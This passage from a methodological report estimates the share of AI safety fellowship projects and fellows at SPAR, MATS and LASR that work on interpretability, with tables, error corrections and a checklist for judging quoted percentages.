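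Some of the labels look like mistakes. Two of the six "developmental" projects are about making a model's calculations reproducible so that an outsider can verify which model is running, and neither is about explaining a model. One project with the mechanistic label, "Self-led LLM agents", is about how agents behave when left alone, and its description doesn't mention model internals.

Other labels are correct but describe a secondary aim. A project on detecting poisoned models belongs mainly to security, and one on monitoring a model's plans through its activations belongs to control. Based on their descriptions, 14 of the 25 are mainly about interpretability. "Interpreting latent reasoning" also belongs in the count, although its only label is "Chain of thought", the term for a model's step-by-step reasoning. That makes 15 of 137, or 11%.

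Dividing each project equally among its labels gives almost the same answer. A project labelled "AI control" and "Mechanistic interpretability", for example, counts as half a project in each. The two interpretability labels then total 15.3 projects, again 11%. This method requires no judgement about each project's main aim, but it keeps SPAR's labelling mistakes.

Applying the wide rule from the MATS poster count without relying on SPAR's labels gives 28 projects (20%). This count leaves out the three mislabelled projects and adds six from other areas, two of which use steering vectors to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor.

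In its call for applications, SPAR reported 18 projects on mechanistic interpretability for the round, about 58 on alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 on policy and governance, and smaller numbers in four other areas. SPAR can count a project in more than one area, so the interpretability share is 18 divided by the number of projects, not by the sum of the seven totals, which is about 166.

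### Why SPAR's share fell

The number of interpretability projects rose from 13 in spring 2025 to 15 in spring 2026, while the full list of projects grew from 43 to 137.

Much of that growth came from policy and biosecurity. Only about four of the spring 2025 titles are clearly on policy, whereas 47 of the spring 2026 projects are labeled as policy, governance or strategy. SPAR also accepted biosecurity projects for the first time in spring 2026, and 13 projects have that label.

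The interpretability share still falls by almost half when policy, strategy and biosecurity projects are excluded. Without its four policy projects, the spring 2025 list has 13 interpretability projects out of 39 (33%). Without the projects that have a policy, strategy or biosecurity label, the spring 2026 list has 15 out of 84 (18%). Projects on the remaining subjects, such as evaluations, control and security, grew from 26 to 69.

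The 2023 and 2025 lists cover projects that ran, while the 2026 catalogue covers projects that mentors offered before SPAR had placed any fellows.

### Offered, filled and finished projects

A project is offered when a mentor proposes it to applicants, filled when at least one fellow joins, and finished when the team produces a result. The share of projects on interpretability can change at each step.

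Part of SPAR's spring 2026 catalogue looks like a menu, although Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". Charles Martinet offered six projects, and Aaron Scher and Anemone Franz offered four each. One of Scher's was an invitation to propose a topic close to his team's work.

Mentors like these may not fill every project they offer. In the first round, BASIS let mentors decide how many fellows to take. All 14 projects from these three mentors are on policy, compute governance or biosecurity, so leaving some unfilled would raise interpretability's share. If each of the three ran only one project, the catalogue would shrink to 126 projects and the share would rise from 11% to 12%. Unfilled interpretability projects would lower the share.

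Of the three rounds, only Spring 2025 has project totals from both before and after the program. SPAR offered 46 projects and listed 43 at Demo Day. If those 43 were all among the 46, interpretability's share of offered projects was between 28% (if none of the missing three were on interpretability) and 35% (if all three were). The Demo Day share of 30% is therefore a fair estimate of the offered share.

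In fall 2025, by contrast, Demo Day advertised more projects than the call for applications. In the call, SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects and expected more than 200 fellows. Kairos, which runs SPAR, later reported 80 projects and 309 fellows. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90 projects. Some teams probably split up, as the "various projects" entries from spring suggest. Dividing the number of interpretability projects at Demo Day by the total number of projects in the call would therefore overstate interpretability's share.

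Projects on the Demo Day list had fellows but did not necessarily produce a paper. Public write-ups are a stricter measure, but few are on record. BASIS links to three from spring 2023, in a list it calls incomplete. One of the three (33%) is on interpretability, but the sample is too small to give a reliable share.

### LASR: five teams at a time

A team of three or four fellows writes each LASR paper, according to the LASR Labs call for winter 2027. The program had five teams in 2023 and produced five papers in 2024. LASR Labs reports that workshops or conferences accepted papers from four of the 2023 teams, and that workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted all five 2024 papers.

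These figures aren't broken down by subject, so they give the size of the cohort but not its interpretability share. With only five papers in 2024, reclassifying one under single-label coding would change the share by 20 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for one project in SPAR's spring 2026 catalogue.

Chance alone can produce large swings between cohorts of this size. Suppose every LASR team in every cohort had a 40% chance of working on interpretability, independently of the others. Two cohorts of five teams would then have the same share only about a quarter of the time, and their shares would differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

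Combining cohorts reduces this problem. The 2023 and 2024 cohorts together have ten teams, so one project changes the combined share by 10 percentage points. However, a combined figure can't show a change from one year to the next.

Counting only accepted papers makes the result even less certain. LASR Labs says that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from spring 2025, and in its winter 2027 call it mentions three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference. If these are the same papers, the cohort wrote about six. If one of the three accepted papers was on interpretability, the share for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 17% to 67%, depending on the other three.

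Converting project counts to fellow counts adds a smaller uncertainty, because team sizes vary. If one team out of five works on interpretability, that is 20% of the projects, but it could be 16% of the fellows (if that team has three members and the others have four) or 25% (if it has four and the others have three).

### The counts in one table

A dash means the source gives a total but no breakdown by subject. "Main aim" means the broad definition with one label per project.

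| Program and round | Unit | Interpretability | Total | Share | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2023 | Projects run | 4 | 11 | 36% | Main aim | BASIS |
| SPAR, spring 2025 | Projects at Demo Day | 13 | 43 | 30% | Main aim, from titles | SPAR |
| SPAR, spring 2025 | Fellows | 45 | 165 | 27% | On at least one of the 13 projects | SPAR |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Projects offered | 15 | 137 | 11% | Main aim | SPAR |
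| SPAR, spring 2026 | Projects offered | 19 | 137 | 14% | "Mechanistic" label | SPAR |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Projects offered | 25 | 137 | 18% | Either interpretability label | SPAR |
| LASR, 2023 | Teams | – | 5 | – | – | LASR Labs |
| LASR, 2024 | Papers | – | 5 | – | – | LASR Labs |
| LASR, spring 2025 | Papers | – | about 6 | – | – | LASR Labs |

In spring 2025, 27% of SPAR fellows worked on interpretability, compared with 16% of MATS fellows that summer. The counting methods differ, since MATS assigned its own labels and the SPAR count relies on titles.

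Several SPAR rounds are missing from the table because the available sources don't show how many projects were on interpretability. For fall 2023, SPAR reported a first wave of 18 projects "predominantly in alignment research", which could include interpretability and much else. For fall 2025, it gave a figure for policy (over 30 projects) but not for interpretability. The spring 2024 projects are in an online database embedded in SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2024), so a saved copy of the page doesn't include them. Spring 2026 is the latest round in the table, and Kairos wrote in January 2026 that it would probably be the only round until the fall.

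Other fellowships publish different kinds of records. Pivotal's call for its seventh cohort, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, lists a topic for each mentor, so it gives only the share of mentors with interpretability topics. AI Safety Camp, which runs online research projects, publishes proposals before its teams form, so counting them would give the share of offered projects that are on interpretability.

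ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, has no row either. In 2024 a commenter estimated that about two thirds of its work was in governance and technical governance. If so, interpretability and all other technical subjects together made up at most about a third. That is an upper limit based on a comment rather than a count, and checking it would require ERA's own list of fellows and projects for that year.

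### The same people in several programs

Adding these programs' totals together would count some people more than once. At SPAR, Andy Arditi studied how language models refuse harmful requests, and he continued that work in Neel Nanda's stream in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort. A post from that cohort announced a forthcoming paper on refusal, which MATS appears to list under summer 2024. The same line of research could therefore be counted as interpretability work in three cohorts.

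Fellows often move between programs. At least six from SPAR's spring 2025 round seem to have started at MATS a month after it ended: Ariana Azarbal, Yeonwoo Jang, Dipika Khullar, Aashiq Muhamed, Amir Nuriyev and Alex Serrano Terre (whom MATS lists as Alex Terre). Some changed subject. Muhamed worked on "systemic alignment" at SPAR and on interpretability at MATS, while Khullar moved from work that included mechanistic interpretability to evaluations. Nuriyev studied information leaks from AI chips in both programs.

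Fellows also return as mentors. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. Azarbal was a SPAR fellow in spring 2025, a MATS fellow that summer and a SPAR mentor the next spring. Uzay Macar, who is listed under interpretability in the MATS summer 2025 catalogue, offered two interpretability projects through SPAR in spring 2026 as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

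Of the 137 projects in SPAR's spring 2026 catalogue, 20 (15%) have a mentor who lists MATS, LASR, ERA or the Anthropic Fellows Program as an affiliation. Some of these mentors may be staff or former fellows, so the 15% measures links between the programs, not how many people are in two programs at once.

Established mentors also appear in more than one program. Stefan Heimersheim supervised three of SPAR's 13 interpretability projects in spring 2025, and Pivotal lists him under mechanistic interpretability. Combined totals should count him once as a mentor but include each of his distinct projects.

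Counting people twice can have little effect on a combined share. SPAR's spring 2025 round and MATS's summer 2025 cohort had 263 fellows between them, of whom 61 worked on interpretability. Removing the six repeated names leaves 257 people, and the share stays between 23% and 24%. Double counting would inflate the total number of people trained more over several years, because more fellows would have had time to move from one program to another.

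Differences in hours matter more. SPAR's spring 2026 projects typically required 5 to 20 hours a week, compared with 40 at MATS. At those rates, the 309 SPAR fellows of fall 2025 did as much work each week as 39 to 155 full-time fellows. Counting every fellow equally across programs would therefore give SPAR's mix of subjects far more weight than its share of the research time. A combined figure for research time has to weight each fellow by hours, which requires knowing the hours for each project.

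## Checking how far the counts can be trusted

Interpretability's share of MATS fellows appears to have fallen from 44% in winter 2023–24 (about 28 of 63) to 16% in summer 2025 (16 of 98). The older figure comes from a comment by Ryan Kidd and the newer one from the labels on research posters, so errors in either could have produced part of the drop. To match the winter share, 44 of the 98 summer fellows would have had to work on interpretability, 28 more than the catalogue shows.

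### Missing records

When a list leaves people out, it is safest to calculate the share twice, first assuming that none of the missing people worked on interpretability and then that all of them did. If a cohort has N fellows, the records leave out m of them, and a coder places k of the listed fellows in interpretability, the share lies between k/N and (k + m)/N.

For summer 2025, k = 16, N = 98 and m = 10, so the share is between 16% and 27%. Even the upper end is 18 percentage points below the winter figure.

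The winter figure may have gaps too, because Kidd gave percentages without a list of fellows. Suppose his 44% covered only 55 people, the total implied by another percentage in the retrospective. Then 24 fellows worked on interpretability and eight of the 63 are unrecorded, so the share of all 63 is between 38% and 51%. Even the lowest winter share is 11 or 12 points above the highest summer share, so the share still fell.

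These bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the missing fellows. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a similar problem, since most people had not taken a test and the tests were imperfect. They narrowed their bounds with assumptions they considered credible about infection among untested people. A comparable assumption for MATS is that the ten missing fellows were no more likely to work on interpretability than the 88 named ones, of whom 18% did. At most two of the ten would then have worked on interpretability, which lowers the upper bound from 27% to 18%.

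The assumption is reasonable. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, the poster session included all fellows' projects. If the catalogue includes all those posters, few whole projects are missing, and the missing fellows are probably co-authors whose names MATS left off.

Researchers who know how the missing people differ from the rest can also reweight the data. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe a survey in which 19 of 244 pregnant participants refused an HIV test. Those who refused were younger and more educated on average. Reweighting the tested participants to match the full group changed the rate of positive tests only from 5.3% to 5.4%. Without any assumption about those who refused, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 13%.

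Some analyses count missing answers as "no" without drawing attention to it. MATS's analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, for example, counts a blank answer about funding as no funding. The 16% figure for summer 2025 likewise counts the ten missing fellows as not working on interpretability, so it is the bottom of the range.

### Wrong labels

Labels can be wrong in two ways. They can miss fellows who worked on interpretability, and they can include fellows who didn't. Two rates describe how often a set of labels gets this right:

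- **Sensitivity** is the proportion of true interpretability fellows whom the labels place in interpretability.
- **Specificity** is the proportion of all other fellows whom the labels leave out of it.

If p is the true share, the labelled share consists of the interpretability fellows the labels catch plus the others they wrongly include:

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

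Solving for p gives the correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Nobody appears to have measured these rates for MATS's labels. In that situation, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values.

#### Assumption 1: the same error rates in both cohorts

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is one source of plausible values for sensitivity and specificity. It tested how well the language model GPT-5.4 could tell whether two items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 other pairs (a specificity of 0.968). Sorting abstracts is a different task, but a careful person might do it about as accurately.

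- Winter 2023–24: (0.444 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.49
- Summer 2025: (0.163 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.16

The corrected fall is 33 points, larger than the observed 28. Any error rates would have this effect if they were the same in both cohorts and the labels were better than chance, because the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), and that divisor is never more than 1. Equal error rates can therefore make a real fall look smaller but can't create one.

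#### Assumption 2: opposite errors

Labeling errors could produce a false fall from winter to summer only if the winter labels were too generous, the summer labels were too strict, or both. For example, the winter labels could have included every interpretability fellow and, wrongly, 20% of the others, while the summer labels missed 40% of interpretability fellows and included no one else.

- Winter 2023–24: (0.444 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.31
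- Summer 2025: (0.163 + 1 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 1 − 1) = 0.27

The decline would shrink to about 3 points only if about nine of the 28 winter fellows were wrongly labelled and the summer labels missed about 11 people.

The counts for the two cohorts could be wrong in opposite directions because they may have been made differently. Kidd may have classified fellows by their mentor's stream, while MATS labelled the summer posters one at a time. The catalogue allows a rough test. Seven mentors supervised at least one interpretability poster, and 20 fellows appear on those mentors' posters. Counting all 20 as interpretability fellows, whatever their own posters were about, gives 20% of the cohort. Among the named fellows, the change of method therefore explains about 4 points of the fall.

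#### How many mistakes would erase the fall

If the winter figure is right, MATS must have mislabeled 28 of the 72 named fellows outside interpretability (39%). If the summer figure is right, the labels for 18 of the 28 winter fellows (64%) must be wrong.

Even a deliberately generous recount of the summer posters gives a lower share than in winter. The wide rule, which adds posters from other tracks about reading or altering a model's internals, gives 21 fellows. Adding seven who worked on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted or monitored, and three who worked on introspection or on detecting a model's internal states from its outputs, brings the total to 31, or 32%. Counting all ten missing fellows as well gives 41, or 42%, which is still slightly below the winter share.

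#### Limits of the correction

A share can be nearly right even when many of the labels behind it are wrong, because false positives and false negatives cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. Similarly, the narrow recount of the summer posters changed ten labels, removing eight fellows and adding two, but the total fell by only six. A list can therefore give an accurate share and still misidentify which fellows work on interpretability.

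False positives also matter more when a category is small, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains for rare kinds of banned content. If labeling wrongly includes 5% of the fellows outside a category, it adds about 3 points to a true share of 44%, but about 4 points to a true share of 16%, which inflates the smaller share by a quarter.

Some assumed error rates are incompatible with the counts. If the summer labels had wrongly included 20% of the fellows who weren't working on interpretability, the labelled share could not have been as low as 16%, and the formula gives a negative share. In the study of recommenders, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the estimate of specificity was based on only three examples.

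*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both are 0.6, the formula divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of five points. The correction can show how large the errors would have to be to matter, but without measured error rates it can't improve on the 16% figure.

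### Removing the largest stream

Neel Nanda's stream had ten fellows in winter 2023–24 and eight in summer 2025. A reader can test whether the stream caused the decline by removing its fellows from both the interpretability count and the cohort total.

| Cohort | All streams | Without Nanda's stream |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 28 of 63 (44%) | 18 of 53 (34%) |
| Summer 2025 | 16 of 98 (16%) | 8 of 90 (9%) |
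| Fall | 28 points | 25 points |

Without Nanda's stream, the share falls by almost as many percentage points. The relative fall is larger, at about three quarters instead of just under two thirds. The winter row is correct only if Kidd counted all ten of Nanda's fellows under interpretability, which is likely but unconfirmed.

The test removes the fellows Nanda supervised, but not everyone he trained. Nanda writes that five people who did only the online training phase for summer 2025 found other MATS mentors. If all five worked on interpretability, the rest of the program had only three interpretability fellows out of 85 (4%) whom he had not trained.

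### Comparing the share with the number of fellows

Interpretability's share of the cohort fell both because the number of fellows working on it dropped from about 28 to 16 and because the cohort grew from 63 to 98.

If the number of interpretability fellows had stayed at 28, growth alone would have lowered their share from 44% to 29%. The loss of 12 fellows lowered it further, to 16%. A little over half of the drop came from growth in other subjects.

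The fall in the number of interpretability fellows is much less certain than the fall in their share. If all ten missing fellows worked on interpretability, the summer cohort had 26, almost as many as the winter cohort. The generous recount gives 31, which would be an increase. We can safely say that interpretability became a smaller part of MATS between these two cohorts, but whether MATS trained fewer interpretability researchers depends on the definition of interpretability and on what the missing fellows worked on.

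### When a confidence interval is useful

A confidence interval measures the uncertainty from studying a random sample instead of a whole group. If researchers drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A complete list of a cohort has no sampling uncertainty, so someone who has correctly classified all 98 fellows knows the cohort's share exactly. The count can still be wrong if names are missing or fellows are mislabeled, but the usual interval doesn't measure those errors.

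The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 78% of the 72 alumni who answered said they were working on AI alignment or control. Alumni chose whether to answer, so with no assumption about the other 85, the share among all of the roughly 157 alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. If MATS had picked the 72 at random, the 95% interval would be roughly 71% to 85%, but using that interval for a sample that wasn't random would be misleading.

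An interval is still useful when a catalogue is too long to code in full. If a reader picks 40 of SPAR's 137 spring 2026 projects at random and finds that six (15%) are on interpretability, the 95% interval for the interpretability share of the whole catalogue is about 6% to 24%.

Intervals can also help judge whether chance could explain a difference between cohorts, if we treat each cohort as one of many that the same program might have produced with slightly different applicants and mentors. If each fellow's subject were independent of the others', the interval for the fall from 44% to 16% would be 28 points, plus or minus 14.

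Fellows in the same stream usually work on similar things, so their subjects are not independent. The average mentor had 2.7 fellows in winter 2023–24 and 1.7 in summer 2025. Treating every three fellows as one independent choice widens the margin to about 25 points, so the fall is still slightly larger than chance would easily explain, though this calculation doesn't show what caused it.

### The rebound in winter 2026

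MATS published a breakdown by subject for the cohort after summer 2025, which is better evidence than the mentor list's range of 11% to 37% of fellows. In a post on the winter 2026 symposium, MATS (2026) reports 87 fellows and sorts their 54 posters into six categories. Interpretability is the largest, with 17 posters (31%), about twice its 15% share in summer 2025.

The post doesn't give the number of fellows on each poster. If no fellow was on more than one poster, at least 17 of the 87 (20%) worked on interpretability. If interpretability teams were average in size, about 27 did, nearly as many as in winter 2023–24.

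Part of the rise may come from labelling. The winter 2026 interpretability category includes work on where monitoring of written reasoning fails and on classifiers that catch bad reasoning. In summer 2025, MATS put five posters on the reliability or monitoring of written reasoning in other tracks. Moving all five into interpretability would raise that cohort's share of posters from 15% to 23%, which would account for 7 of the 16 percentage points of the rise. This probably overstates the effect of labelling, since MATS also put some work on monitoring written reasoning under oversight and control in winter 2026.

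Nanda's stream doesn't explain the rise either. He planned to take about eight fellows that winter, working in pairs. If they produced four posters, as his fellows did in summer 2025, interpretability's share of posters outside his stream rose from 10% (7 of 67) to 26% (13 of 50).

The fall from 44% to 16% therefore compares a high cohort with a low one. It holds under every test above, but the summer 2025 figure is a poor guide to the cohort that followed. The closest figures for a longer comparison using projects are the 52% of talks that featured interpretability in winter 2023–24 and the 31% of posters in winter 2026, a fall of 21 points. Some of that fall may come from counting talks that only partly concerned interpretability.

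### Incentives in self-reported figures

MATS produced nearly all of these figures itself and had reasons to prefer a lower interpretability share. It publicly promised to reduce that share after winter 2023–24, so it may have been tempted to put borderline projects in other categories.

Funding could add to the pressure. Rocket and colleagues write that the number of fellows MATS can support depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. Such a program benefits from describing its research in terms that funders like.

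Published shares also attract criticism. The reader who objected to the mix of projects in the *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* saw it as a possible sign of "Goodhart-ing", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. The labels can become less reliable in the same way if a program knows that outsiders will judge it by the percentages.

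The labels show little sign that MATS understates how much of its work is interpretability. In summer 2025, it labelled two posters as interpretability although the resulting papers used only the models' answers and training data, and it could easily have called them evaluations. In winter 2026, it reported interpretability as the largest category, two years after promising to reduce it. Figures are more credible when they go against the reporter's interest, and readers can check the summer labels against the abstracts.

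Outside counts avoid some of these incentives. Garg, for example, labelled projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme. But outside counts can still differ in their units, and a total that combined projects with streams could not be compared with a share of fellows.

### A checklist for any quoted share

1. **Unit.** Find out whether the percentage refers to fellows, projects, talks, papers or mentors. Don't compare two figures with different units without converting one of them.
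2. **Definition.** Check whether it covers all interpretability or only the mechanistic kind, and whether it includes black-box work.
3. **Labelling rule.** Check whether each project has one label or several. If the shares of all subjects add up to more than 100%, some projects probably count more than once.
4. **Stage.** Separate targets and offered projects from accepted fellows and finished work.
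5. **Total.** Look for a list of names that matches the total, and make sure the total isn't just the number of people who answered a survey.
6. **Missing people.** Calculate k/N and (k + m)/N. If the two would lead to different conclusions, the records are too incomplete to settle the question.
7. **Same method.** For a change over time, check that the same rule applies to both cohorts. If it doesn't, recode one cohort by the other's rule.
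8. **Break-even errors.** Work out how many fellows would have to be mislabelled to erase the change, then count the borderline cases. A change that depends on fewer mistakes than there are borderline cases is not secure.
9. **Largest stream.** Remove it from both the count and the total, and see whether the result still holds.
10. **Number of fellows.** Put the number beside the share, especially if the cohort has grown.
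11. **Neighbouring cohorts.** Look at the cohorts before and after. Two points can't show a trend.
12. **Source.** Ask who chose the labels and what result they would have liked. Give more weight to a figure if its source also published the list behind it.
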